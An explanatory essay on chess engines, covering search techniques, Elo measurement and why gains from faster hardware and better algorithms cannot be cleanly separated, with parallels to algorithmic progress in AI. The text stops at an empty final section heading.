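# Why hardware and algorithmic gains in chess engines cannot be cleanly separated

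## How chess engines turn computing power into playing strength

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer that examined about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match. Engines have kept improving since then, as computers have become much faster and programmers have found better ways to use them. A strong 2020s engine on a 2020s computer easily beats a strong 1990s engine on a 1990s computer. How much of that gap comes from the computer, and how much from the program?

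Better hardware and better algorithms have both made chess engines stronger. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites an experiment suggesting that a modern program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC, and notes that old programs play much better on modern computers. Quantifying each contribution is much harder, and understanding why requires knowing what an engine does with its time.

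### Search and evaluation

The two parts of an engine that matter most here are search and evaluation. Search plays out possible continuations on an internal board. Evaluation scores the positions at the end of those continuations without looking further ahead.

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described both search and evaluation before anyone had a computer that could run them properly. His evaluation counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each pawn weakness, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way. Strong engines now mostly use a neural network for evaluation, but the search still uses only the number it produces.

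The search then treats each side as choosing the move that is best for itself, a rule called minimax. Shannon's example has three moves for White and three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. Plain minimax evaluates all nine final positions to find this move.

Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with less work. Call White's moves A, B and C, and suppose the replies to A lead to scores of +1, +4 and +3. White can count on at least +1. The engine turns to B, and the first reply it tries gives −7. Black may have something better still, but that no longer matters, because White already has a move worth +1 and will not choose B. The engine skips the other two replies. With C, the first reply gives +2 and the second gives −6, so the engine skips the third. It has evaluated six positions instead of nine, at no risk of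 choosing a worse move than minimax would. (Alpha and beta are the scores that the two sides can already count on. The engine carries them along as it goes deeper.)

The saving depends on the order in which the engine tries the moves. Had it started with B, gone on to C and left A until last, it would have evaluated all nine. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives a formula, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved, for the best possible case. With w moves in every position and a search d plies deep (a ply is one move by one side), the engine must evaluate at least

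w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets round d/2 up and down. For Shannon's little tree that makes 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Chess has about 35 moves in a typical position, so a six-ply search has roughly 1.8 billion final positions, of which a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search evaluates 85,749.

### The price of one more ply

The work grows very fast with search depth. Shannon estimated that a position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side multiplies the possibilities by about a thousand. Looking three moves ahead for each side takes about a billion evaluations. At one microsecond each, which Shannon thought very optimistic, choosing a single move would take more than 16 minutes.

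Modern hardware is much faster than Shannon assumed. Stockfish 18, the January 2026 release of a free engine that volunteers maintain, can search over 500 million positions a second on the highest-end machines, according to its developers. At that rate, Shannon's billion evaluations take two seconds. But searching a fourth move for each side would multiply the work by a thousand again and take about half an hour. With plain minimax, a computer 500 times faster than the one Shannon optimistically assumed therefore can't search one extra move for each side in the same time.

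How much deeper an engine can search with more computing power depends on its effective branching factor, the factor by which the work grows when the search goes one ply deeper. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* puts this factor at about 6, close to the square root of 35, for an engine that relies on alpha-beta cutoffs alone. Selective search, which skips moves judged unpromising or searches them less deeply, brings it below 2. The Stockfish developers report about 1.5 for their engine in deep searches, but they calculate it slightly differently, as the nth root of the total number of positions searched to depth n.

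If the factor is b, a computer s times faster reaches log s / log b plies deeper in the same time.

| Effective branching factor | Extra plies from doubling the speed | Extra plies from a 500-fold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (plain minimax) | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 (alpha-beta with good move ordering) | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| 2 (selective search) | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 1.5 (very selective search) | 1.7 | 15.3 |

The same faster computer can let one program search less than two plies deeper and another fifteen, depending on their branching factors. In the forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Ed Schröder, who wrote the engine Rebel, said that doubling the speed still added so much strength because branching factors had fallen from 3 or 4 to between 1.5 and 2 over about twenty years.

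The table does not measure playing strength. A ply of very selective search covers less than a ply of minimax because the engine skips most of the moves, and the Stockfish developers admit that their engine can miss a short checkmate that a plain search would find at a lower depth. For the same reason, reported depths are a poor way to compare different programs. *Useful data*, the Stockfish project's collection of test results, records that version 10 needed 338 times as many positions as version 17 to reach depth 49 from the starting position, which corresponds to branching factors of about 1.68 and 1.49 respectively. This does not make version 17 equivalent to a 338-fold speedup, because depth 49 does not mean quite the same thing in the two versions.

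### Measuring strength

To compare programs one has to play games, and the usual way of expressing the results is the Elo scale, on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

If D = 200, then 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316 and E is 1/1.316, or 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. The international chess federation, FIDE, uses printed tables. Its *Some comments on the Rating system*, from an older edition of the FIDE handbook, calls the formula a close approximation to them. The tables that FIDE (2023) approved also give 0.76 for a difference of 200, but for 400 they give 0.92, while the formula gives 0.91.

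Engine testers mostly use the formula in reverse, to calculate a rating difference from a match score. The Stockfish developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 79 draws and 2 losses. The victory is convincing, but the score is only 58.5 out of 100, which corresponds to a rating difference of about 60 Elo.

The measured Elo gain also depends on how the match is set up. In *Useful data*, with the same thinking time, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 164 Elo from openings chosen to give one side an advantage, but by only 72 Elo from a set of ordinary three-move openings. Strong engines mostly draw from level positions, and draws pull the score towards one half, which shrinks the measured difference. Ratings from different lists are hard to compare because only rating differences have meaning and each list sets its own zero point. Any attempt to divide an Elo gain between hardware and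 algorithms therefore starts with a quantity that already depends on the openings and the opponents.

### Thinking time as a substitute for hardware

A node is one position that the search visits, and nodes per second is the usual measure of an engine's speed. It works well for a single version of a single engine, where more nodes per second means stronger play. The Stockfish developers have added a command that uses the figure to benchmark a computer, and the processor industry's standard test suite now includes a chess engine, as SPEC's *706.stockfish_r* describes. The figure is much less useful for comparing versions. Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases* warns that a new evaluation can change the number of nodes per second without that change reflecting a difference in strength.

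The time control is the thinking time allowed in a game. Testers write 60+0.6 for sixty seconds plus 0.6 seconds for every move played. On a given machine, the time control sets the computing budget, the amount of computation an engine can use on a move. An engine that visits a million nodes a second visits ten million in ten seconds. It would visit five million in ten seconds on a machine half as fast, or in five seconds on the original machine. In the simplest case, with one processor core and the same memory, the two five-million-node searches go through the same nodes in the same order and return the same move.

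This is why testers who want to know how an engine would perform on a slower computer usually reduce its thinking time instead of running it on one. Doing so is easy and lets them simulate any slower speed.

Another option is to fix the number of nodes instead of the time. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) counts search visits per move so that faster hardware finishes sooner but does not search more. But a fixed count does not capture gains from code that processes each node faster, which is one way programs improve.

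Shortening the clock imitates a slower processor of the same kind, but real old computers also differed in other ways, including memory. Engines keep a table of positions they have already searched, so they can look up the result when a different order of moves leads to the same position. *Useful data* reports that cutting this table from 256 megabytes to 1 lowered Stockfish 15.1's rating by about 95 Elo at a time control of 240+2.4. Cutting it from 64 megabytes to 1 lowered the rating by about 48 Elo at 60+0.6, where the table fills up more slowly. The effect of a small memory therefore depends on how long the engine searches, so no fixed correction can account for it.

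Eight cores can visit nearly eight times as many nodes as one, but they partly duplicate each other's work, so they add somewhat less strength than a single core running eight times as fast. In one of the Stockfish project's older tests, at a time control of 60+0.6, the engine gained 179 Elo from running on eight threads instead of one, and 218 from running on one thread with eight times as much time. A test that represents faster hardware only by changing the thinking time does not measure this difference.

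For a reader who wants a single speed ratio between two computers, the most awkward omission is probably the instruction set, the list of basic operations a processor can carry out.

 

How much slower an old computer is than a new one depends on the program it runs. Regan describes how engines came to store the board as 64-bit numbers, with one bit for each square. A 64-bit processor can then update a rook's range in two machine cycles. A 32-bit processor has to handle each number in two halves, so a program that stores the board this way loses more speed on the older machine than one that does not. The problem is worse for neural evaluation, which relies on instructions that 1990s processors did not have.

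### Diminishing returns

Doubling the computation available to an engine nearly always makes it stronger, but each doubling tends to add fewer Elo points than the last. This is partly due to chess itself. A shallow search misses simple tactics that a slightly deeper one finds, but as the search deepens, another ply changes the chosen move in fewer positions.

The Elo scale itself explains part of this. Regan points out that if an engine can draw a certain share of its games against any opponent, there is a limit to how far above it anyone can be rated. If that share is half, the engine scores at least 0.25 points per game, and by the Elo formula no opponent can be rated more than about 191 points above it based on the games between them, even with perfect play.

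The effect showed up early. Ken Thompson, testing the chess machine Belle against itself, found a steady gain of about 200 Elo per ply at single-digit depths, but according to Regan a follow-up with Joe Condon found the gains shrinking beyond depth 7. Braun's recent engine, which learned chess by playing itself, shows the same pattern over a wider range:

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
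|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,456 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The exact shape of this curve is uncertain. Each rating comes from a 100-game match and has a margin of error of about 50 points either way. Braun also ran several lines of search in parallel at the two largest budgets, each choosing its path without the others' pending results, which may have weakened the engine's play. But the drop from 469 to 137 is too large for the margins of error to explain.

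So the Elo an unchanged program gains from a computer ten times faster depends on how much computing power it had to begin with.

To divide progress in chess engines cleanly, we would need two numbers, one for hardware and one for software, that add up to the whole gain. Neither number could depend on the machine used for the comparison. The new program's lead over the old one would have to be the same on a computer from the 1990s as on one from the 2020s.

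## When a gain can be divided between hardware and software, and when it cannot

Comparing the new program's lead on the two machines takes four ratings, because each program has to play on each machine. Around 2009, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, and Don Dailey, who wrote Komodo, argued about how to collect them in *Hardware vs Software*, a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess. Hyatt proposed playing a program from 2000 against a fixed opponent, first on a computer from 2000 and then on one from 2009, and repeating both tests with the program's 2009 version. He wrote that the results would show how much of the gain came from hardware and how much from software.

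| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | A | B |
| New program | C | D |

The whole gain is D − A. The new machine alone adds B − A, and the new program alone adds C − A. If these two add up to the whole, the division is finished. The amount by which they miss it is the interaction:

I = D − B − C + A

The part of the joint gain that neither the new hardware nor the new software produces alone equals the new program's lead on the new machine, D − B, minus its lead on the old machine, C − A.

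When I is not zero, the hardware gain calculated from Hyatt's four ratings depends on the order of the upgrades. It is B − A if the computer is upgraded first and D − C if the program is replaced first. These values differ by I, and the table gives no reason to prefer either. An interaction can arise because the rating scale is curved, or because the new program really needs the new machine.

### The curved rating scale

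Suppose a program plays at 2,000 Elo with a computing budget of 1, at 2,300 with a budget of 10 and at 2,500 with a budget of 100. A new machine is ten times faster, and a new program plays as well on any budget as the old one does on ten times that budget. The old program on the old machine (A) plays at 2,000. Either improvement alone (B and C) raises that to 2,300, and both together (D) raise it to 2,500. The interaction is −100, because the two improvements together add 500 points, while their separate gains sum to 600.

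Whichever improvement we count first gets 300 of the 500 points and the other gets 200, even though both did exactly the same thing. The second gets fewer points only because a factor of ten adds less strength to an engine that is already strong. Returns diminish less sharply in this example than in Braun's results.

The problem goes away if we measure the gain in computation instead of Elo. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which an old program's computing budget must grow for it to match the new program. Here it is 10. The machine also contributes a factor of 10, for a total of 100. On a logarithmic scale, each accounts for half of the total, whichever change comes first.

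The term comes from machine learning research, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) credits it to Davidson and colleagues, but chess programmers had the idea earlier. In the 2009 thread, Dailey suggested playing an old program against a new one and adjusting the time control until they were evenly matched. The ratio of their thinking times would then be an "H factor", or handicap.

### The condition for a clean split

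A gain can be divided exactly between hardware and software only if the new program multiplies the effective budget by the same factor at every budget. If r(c) is the old program's rating with budget c, the new program's rating must be r(kc), with the same k for every c. A machine m times faster then gives the old program a rating of r(mc) and the new one a rating of r(kmc). The software factor k and the hardware factor m multiply, and neither depends on the other.

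Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, state the same condition for training language models. They treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C) of the old algorithm's budget C, so that the new algorithm matches the old one's performance with a budget of C/f(C). A comparison at any one budget is enough if f is constant, but if f varies, the result applies only to the budget at which it was measured. At some points f is undefined, because the old algorithm has stopped improving and no budget would let it match the new one.

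On a graph of Elo against the logarithm of the compute budget, a clean gain shifts the whole curve left by a fixed distance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a straight line in log compute, so a gain that is the same at every scale shifts the line, while one that depends on scale changes its slope. Shifting a straight line left also raises it by a fixed amount, so the split is clean in Elo as well as in computation. Chess curves bend, so shifting one left by a fixed distance raises it by different amounts at different budgets. The lead can therefore be the same on both machines when measured in Elo or in computation, but not in both.

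Even when a new program is better on every machine, the gain can't be cleanly divided between hardware and software if its size depends on the machine. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, give quicksort as an example of an absolute improvement, since it beats bubble sort, a simpler way to sort a list, regardless of scale. But its advantage grows with the length of the list. Bubble sort takes roughly n² steps for n items and quicksort roughly n log n, so quicksort is about 100 times faster on a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster on a million (ignoring constant factors). How much of the progress in sorting came from quicksort therefore depends on the length of the list.

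The split also needs a single figure for m, the speed of the new machine relative to the old. Hyatt and Dailey disagreed about that figure in September 2010, in a thread with Dann Corbit called *harware [sic] vs software advances*. Dailey used benchmarks of the engine Rebel on one processor core and got about 100 for the fifteen years since 1995. Hyatt compared Crafty's speed on a 1995 Pentium, 30,000 nodes per second, with about 27 million on an eight-core machine, and got 900. The eight cores account for most of the difference, since 900 divided by 8 is about 112. But a program benefits from eight cores only if it is written to search on all of them, so the hardware factor already includes a decision about software.

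### Programs that need the new machine

Now take a different set of ratings.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| New program | 2,050 | 2,500 |

The total gain is again 500 points. Hardware accounts for 200 points (40%) if it comes first and 450 (90%) if it comes last. The interaction is +250 points, half of the total.

Diminishing returns cannot explain these figures. If the new program were equivalent to the old one with a larger compute budget, it would start higher on the same curve, so the new machine, which adds 200 points to the old program, could add at most 200 to the new one. The new program would then reach at most 2,250, but it reaches 2,500. So if returns diminish, a positive interaction shows that the new program and the new machine complement each other. A negative interaction is harder to interpret, because diminishing returns alone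 produce one and may hide some complementarity.

Expressing the software gain as a multiple of computation doesn't help here either. Suppose the new machine is ten times faster and the old program gains 200 points from every tenfold increase in computation. To match the new program's 50-point lead on the old machine, the old program would need about 1.8 times as much computation. To match its 300-point lead on the new machine, it would need about 32 times as much. With diminishing returns, the two factors would differ even more.

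Erdil and Besiroglu explain this behavior with an analogy from the theory of algorithms. A method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the problem can be slower than one whose running time grows with the square, if the first has a large fixed overhead and the problem is small. A programmer with a slow computer would be right to choose the method that scales worse. A chess example is the strong form of null-move pruning that Hyatt mentioned. This selective search technique gives the opponent a free move and cuts the search short if the position still looks good. The strong form would have been dangerous in 1990, when searches were only about five plies deep.

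*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a gain cannot be divided. Research on AI progress usually models capability as A times T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation spent on training, and gains in this model can always be divided cleanly between the two. In the alternative model, better algorithms help only while A is less than T, and once A reaches T, capability stays at T². If A and T both start at 10, capability is 100. Doubling only A leaves it at 100, doubling only T raises it to 200, and doubling both raises it to 400. The same algorithmic improvement therefore adds nothing at the original level of computation but doubles capability once computation has doubled.

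Some evidence suggests that hardware and software gains are complementary in chess. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) compared Stockfish 8 at reduced speeds with the best engines of earlier years and found that its advantage narrowed at the speed of 386 PCs, the machines of the late 1980s. Hippke commented that you can't do much with any algorithm on very slow hardware. A constant compute-equivalent gain would normally produce a larger Elo lead on slow hardware, where extra computation adds more Elo. But the older engines were different programs, each from its own year, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with a single old program at every speed.

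The clearest measurements come from outside chess. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one. A set of later refinements to the Transformer helped by about the same factor at every scale they tested. The same field can therefore contain both gains that can be separated from hardware and gains that can't. They estimate that about a decade of algorithmic progress was worth perhaps a factor of 20 in total at small computing budgets, less than the factor of 32 they allow for Moore's law over ten years. At 2023 budgets their estimate is 3,360, but this extrapolates far beyond their experiments, and changing one assumption by 25% can move it as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Even at 485,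 software would have mattered more than hardware, the reverse of the result at small budgets.

### Averaging over the orders

If each improvement's share of the gain depends on which comes first, one can calculate the shares for every order and average them. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it is used to divide the proceeds of cooperation. Erdil and Besiroglu used it to divide progress in image recognition between algorithms, computation and data, averaging over the six possible orders.

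Two factors can be added in only two orders. In the second example, hardware adds 200 points in one order and 450 in the other, for an average of 325, or 65% of the gain. Software adds 50 or 300, for an average of 175, or 35%. This method credits each factor with the gain it produces alone plus half of the interaction.

The method is a sensible choice for anyone who has to publish one percentage. The shares always add up to the whole, and two factors that play identical roles get equal credit. In the first example, with the curved scale, it gives 250 points to each side, which agrees with the answer in terms of computation.

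The four ratings don't show how to divide the 250 points of interaction between hardware and software, because those points appear only when the new program runs on the new machine. Halving them treats the two sides fairly, but no further games could show that split to be wrong. The result also depends on how many factors we list. Suppose the new program has a new search and a new evaluation, and the 250 points appear only when both are present on the new machine. If we count search and evaluation separately, the Shapley method splits the interaction three ways, and hardware's share drops from 65% to 57% even though the ratings are the same.

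Hyatt ran into the same difficulty without using game theory. In the 2010 thread he imagined giving hardware 66% of the credit when a programmer adapts a program to a new chip, but only 33% when the chip makes practical an idea the programmer already wanted to use. He concluded, "Messy, eh?" If the interaction in the example were divided this way, hardware would get 73% of the total gain under the first rule and 57% under the second.

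Hyatt preferred to count any change made purely to exploit new hardware as hardware progress. Dailey objected that this excluded most of what chess programmers do. They disagreed especially about parallel search, which divides the work among several cores. Dailey saw it as hard-won software, while Hyatt counted the extra cores as hardware and pointed out that his own parallel search dated from the 1980s, so it could not be an advance made since 1995. I doubt any measurement would have settled this disagreement.

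### Christiano's two matches

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, suggested giving this disputed territory a category of its own. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) he divided progress in chess engines into three factors:

1. better software
2. bigger computers
3. software that is better adapted to the new, bigger computers

Christiano wanted to know how quickly research improves software, as a guide to how AI might develop. Chess was useful for this because it has a long history with a consistent measure of performance. He thought public information was enough to separate the first two factors but not to measure the third, so he offered a prize of up to $10,000 for an experiment that would measure it.

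The experiment consists of two matches between two engines from very different times, each among the best of its day. In the first match, the old engine runs on its native hardware, the kind of machine it was written for, and the testers cut the new engine's computing power until it can only just win. This isolates the first factor, because it measures how much better the new software is at the job the old engine was built for. In the second match, the new engine runs on its native hardware, and the testers raise the old engine's computing power until it can compete. This measures the first and third factors together.

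Christiano gave a hypothetical example. The new engine might need only 1% of the old hardware, a 100-fold gain, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware. Dividing 10,000 by 100 leaves a factor of 100 for adaptation. If the gain split cleanly, both matches would give the same number and the adaptation factor would be 1.

Christiano acknowledged that the old-hardware match understates what software research could have achieved if people have stopped writing for small machines. mhull had already remarked, in *harware vs software advances*, that someone would have to spend time optimising new software for old hardware, and doubted that a modern program made to fit a 1980s-style processor with a tiny memory would do well against the dedicated chess computers of that era. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises a similar possibility for AI, that researchers developed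 algorithms suited to large budgets because budgets were growing. Christiano's remedy was to use whichever modern engine plays best on a very small computer, even if a different modern engine plays in the other match.

He also asked for several controls. The new engine should have no more memory than the old machine had. The testers should leave out any opening books, endgame tables and learned heuristics that took more computation to produce than the old team had available, or else measure their effect. They should also use a third engine to check that the result was not specific to one pairing. In the comments he also asked for the speed of both engines on both machines, and for graphs of each engine's Elo against nodes per move with old and new amounts of memory. Such graphs would show where the rating curve bends, which four ratings are too few to show.

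Hippke had already done much of the first half, and took up the rest that month in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Whatever the matches show, measuring the third factor does not settle whether hardware or software deserves the credit for it. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a December 2021 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman leaned towards hardware, because much software work consists of adapting to new machines. Charlie Steiner replied that modern Stockfish beats historical engines even with equal resources, except on computers with too little memory to load it. Both can be right, because even if Stockfish wins on the old machine, a large part of its lead on the new one can come from adaptation.

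### A share that changes with time

In the same discussion Steiner offered a toy formula, based on a glance at Hippke's graphs and leaving out all the constants:

Elo = log(log(compute)) + time

The first term is the contribution of hardware, with steeply diminishing returns. The second is software, which adds the same amount every year. If computing power grows exponentially, we can choose the unit of time so that compute = e^t. Then log(compute) is simply t, and the formula becomes Elo = log t + t. Its rate of growth is

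1/t + 1

where 1/t comes from hardware and 1 from software. Hardware's share of current progress is therefore 1/(1 + t). It is half when t = 1, a fifth when t = 4 and a tenth when t = 9. Computers keep improving at the same exponential rate throughout, and programmers do not speed up. The share falls because each doubling of computing power adds less than the one before.

Steiner did not fit the formula to data and wondered whether it was worth guessing at the details of chess. The formula's general shape is plausible, since Hippke, in the comments on Christiano's proposal, put the gain from doubling the computation at about 300 Elo when very little is used and about 30 after some ten doublings. The dates at which hardware would have stopped dominating depend entirely on the missing constants.

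The formula is also the reverse of the first example. Hardware and software do not interact in Elo, because a year of software progress adds the same number of points on every machine, but the compute-equivalent gain is not constant. An advance worth log 2 in the formula's units, about 0.69, has the same effect as squaring the old program's budget, which multiplies a budget of 100 by 100 and a budget of 1,000 by 1,000. The gain can therefore be split exactly when it is measured in Elo, but has no fixed split when it is measured in computation.

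### Naming the machine and the level of play

A defender of these divisions can reply that most people who ask about hardware and software have a particular machine in mind. In the second example, a player who installs the new program on an old computer gains 50 points, while a player who already has the new program and buys the new computer gains 450. Both figures are valid measurements, and neither player needs to know how much hardware contributed to past progress in chess.

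Christiano made a similar point about computing budgets by distinguishing two questions that have different answers. The first is how much less computation a team in 1995 would have needed to win that year's championship with software from twenty years later. The second is how much computation the old software would need to reach the later standard, although he judged from Hippke's results that the old programs basically could not reach it.

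Any division of a gain between hardware and software has to specify the level of play, because the result can depend on the target. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms halved the computation required every 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy, but every 0.67 months for 88%. An old method can soon reach an easy target with more computation alone, so better algorithms seem to matter less there.

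Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a fixed compute budget is the right choice. Drawing on work by Gundlach and colleagues, it puts the gain from better language-model algorithms between 2017 and 2025 at a factor of 21,400 if budgets grow as they actually did, and at 155 if they stay at 10^18 operations. The second figure is more relevant to what research could achieve without bigger computers.

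A useful split also requires specifying the old program. In the 2009 thread, Dailey favoured comparing Fritz with Fritz because its developers had worked on it continuously, while another contributor insisted on using the best program from each date. Uri Blass added that the 1999 program that was strongest on computers of that year might not be the strongest on a modern one. Changing the old program could therefore alter the hardware gain as well as the software gain.

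A gain is easier to divide over a short period. Suppose that hardware and software in the second example had each made only a tenth of their progress, and that the interaction grows in proportion to both. Hardware alone would add 20 points, software alone 5, and the two together another 2.5. Hardware's share would then lie between 73% and 82%, compared with 40% to 90% over the full period. The full gain could be divided by adding up many such small steps in the order they happened. Hardware's share would approach 65% if hardware and software had advanced side by side, and would be 40% if all the new hardware had arrived before any of the new software. The historical record would set the order instead of a convention, but testers would need ratings for each year's program on both that year's machine and the next year's.

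## Tests of search techniques at different depths and speeds

Such ratings are much easier to collect for a single technique than for a whole program. A tester switches the technique off, changes nothing else in the engine, and plays the two versions at several time controls. If the Elo gain from the technique shrinks as thinking time increases, diminishing returns may fully explain the decline. If the gain grows, the technique and the extra computation complement each other.

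Most of these techniques reduce the work spent on some moves, an approach Shannon had already described in 1950. His type A strategy searches every move to a fixed depth, while type B follows forcing lines further and drops moves that look pointless. He expected type A to play slowly and badly, and preferred type B.

Early computers were so slow that programmers had little choice but to search only some of the moves. Alex Bernstein's 1957 program, which ran on an IBM 704, considered seven moves in each position and looked four plies ahead, which makes 7⁴, or 2,401, final positions. With 30 moves in each position, there would have been 810,000. But a program that picks seven moves by rule of thumb will sometimes leave out the best one, and faster computers made it practical to examine every move. David Slate and Larry Atkin switched to this full-width search with Chess 4.0 in 1973, and for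 the next two decades most of the strongest programs examined every move to some minimum depth.

Selective search came back in the 1990s in a different form. Engines now searched a move briefly and used the result to decide whether to search it more, instead of judging it by its appearance. A preliminary search is informative only if it is deep enough to find something, so the method probably needs a minimum amount of computing power.

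### Null-move pruning

Suppose White is to move with ten plies left to search, and White's position looks so good that Black would have played differently earlier to avoid it. The engine has White pass, which gives Black two moves in a row, and then searches the resulting position to a reduced depth. If White's position is still too good for Black to allow, a real move would almost certainly have done at least as well, so the engine stops searching that position.

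Programmers call the reduction R. With R = 3, the pass uses one ply and the reduction three more, which leaves six plies instead of the nine that would follow a real move. At a branching factor of 3, the shorter search visits 1/27 as many positions. If passing loses White's advantage, the shorter search was wasted and the engine still has to search the real moves.

Null-move pruning can also give a wrong answer in zugzwang, where passing would be better than any legal move. Engines usually guard against this by not trying a null move when the side to move has only its king and pawns. But in the thread *Interesting null-move test*, Hyatt reported that removing this guard from Crafty changed its rating by no more than a couple of Elo.

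The other danger is that the reduced search ends before Black's threat appears. A six-ply search will reveal most threats, but if only five plies remained before the reduction, R = 3 leaves just one. This is why Hyatt thought R = 3 would have failed miserably on a 60 MHz Pentium.

Engines therefore tend to reduce more when more depth remains. Mark Lefler tried this in 2007 by raising R from 3 to 4 when more than seven plies remained. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Null Move Pruning Test Results* gives a gain of about 50 Elo in a first test and 20 in a second, but each test had only about 100 games, so neither figure is very reliable. In Stockfish's source code from 2025, a null move cuts a 12-ply search to at most 3 plies and a 30-ply search to at most 15. The engine also checks a successful null move with a second search, which disables null moves for part of its depth. It runs this check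 only when 16 or more plies remain, so an engine that never reached that depth would never use it.

### Late move reductions

Engines try the most promising moves first, so a move far down the list is rarely the best. With late move reductions (LMR), the engine searches the first move or first few to full depth and later moves one or more plies less deeply. If a later move beats the best score so far, the engine searches it again to full depth.

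At a branching factor of 3, a two-ply reduction cuts the work of searching a move to a ninth. The engine therefore saves time unless it has to repeat more than eight in nine of these searches at full depth. Ed Schröder reported in a forum thread that Stockfish 1.8, from 2010, typically reached 20 to 22 plies in the middlegame with LMR and 15 or 16 without it.

An engine that searches late moves less deeply may miss a good one whose strength appears only in the plies it skipped. A two-ply reduction shortens a four-ply search to two plies, but a fifteen-ply search only to thirteen. Engines also search to depth 1, then 2, then 3, until time runs out, so an engine may find in a later pass a move that it underestimated earlier. A slow computer completes fewer passes in the same time.

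### Singular extensions

Singular extensions add work to a search. The team that built Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, introduced them in the late 1980s to look further along lines in which one side has only one good move at each turn.

When Stockfish's hash table already holds a strong move for a position, the engine searches the other moves to about half the remaining depth. If none of them comes close to the stored score, the stored move is singular, and Stockfish searches it one ply deeper than usual, or up to three plies deeper when the gap is large.

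The engine spends time on the test and on searching the longer line that may follow, but it makes fewer mistakes in positions where a single forced reply decides the game. According to the 2025 source code, Stockfish runs the test only when about six or more plies remain, and lowers that minimum by one ply once it has completed a 30-ply search. A program limited to five plies would gain nothing from this version of the technique, nor would one with too little memory to keep the stored move.

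### The hash table

An engine stores the positions it has already searched in a hash table, also called a transposition table. Each entry holds a score, the search depth and the best move found. When the position recurs, the engine can use the score immediately if the earlier search was deep enough. Otherwise it tries the stored move first. Alpha-beta prunes the most when the best move is searched first, so even the result of a shallow search is useful.

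Looking up a position in the transposition table takes some time, but the table's main demand is for memory. An engine needs a larger table as it visits more positions, because when the table is too full, the engine overwrites results it could have used later. For games on one thread, Stockfish's documentation recommends 16 megabytes at 10+0.1 (10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move), 64 at 60+0.6 and 192 at 180+1.8. With eight threads, it recommends 512 megabytes at 60+0.6.

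In the Stockfish tests described earlier, a hash table that was too small lowered Elo more in longer games. The hash table's contribution thus depends on both processor speed and memory size. A faster processor needs more memory to benefit fully from its speed, and more memory helps little if the processor is too slow to fill it.

### Counting plies

Null moves and late move reductions together lower the effective branching factor. In the *Hardware vs Software* thread, which began in 2008, a contributor called Roberson used this to argue that software had mattered more than hardware. Roberson put the factor at 4 in the early 1990s and 2 in 2008. At a depth of 20 plies, a factor of 4 gives 4²⁰ positions and a factor of 2 gives 2²⁰, so the newer search examines 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, times fewer positions. Roberson asked whether hardware had produced as large a gain since 1992.

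The factor of about a million is the ratio 4²⁰/2²⁰, so it depends on the choice of 20 plies. If both programs search N positions, the one with a branching factor of 4 reaches log₄ N plies and the one with a branching factor of 2 reaches log₂ N, exactly twice as many.

| Positions searched | Plies at a factor of 4 | Plies at a factor of 2 | Gain in plies | Positions the older program needs to reach the same depth |
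|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 16.8 million |
| 1,048,576 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1.1 trillion |

To reach the same depth, the older program must search N² positions instead of N. Its budget must therefore grow by a factor of N, which is 4,096 in the first row and about a million in the second. If depth were the same as strength, the compute-equivalent gain would equal the original budget and so would grow in proportion to it.

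Search depth is an imperfect measure of playing strength. Uri Blass objected that the branching factor proves nothing, because programs that prune more play worse at the same depth. Hyatt, who disagreed with Blass on most other points, also said that modern plies contain significantly more errors.

A crude way to allow for this is to count each ply of the more selective search as a fraction q of an ordinary one. The gain is then (2q − 1) log₄ N ordinary plies. If q is three quarters, the gain is 3 plies at 4,096 positions and 5 at about a million. If q is one half, there is no gain at any budget. The advantage grows with the budget as long as q is constant and above a half, but the value of a selective ply may change with depth, and only playing games can show whether it does.

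### Removing techniques from Crafty

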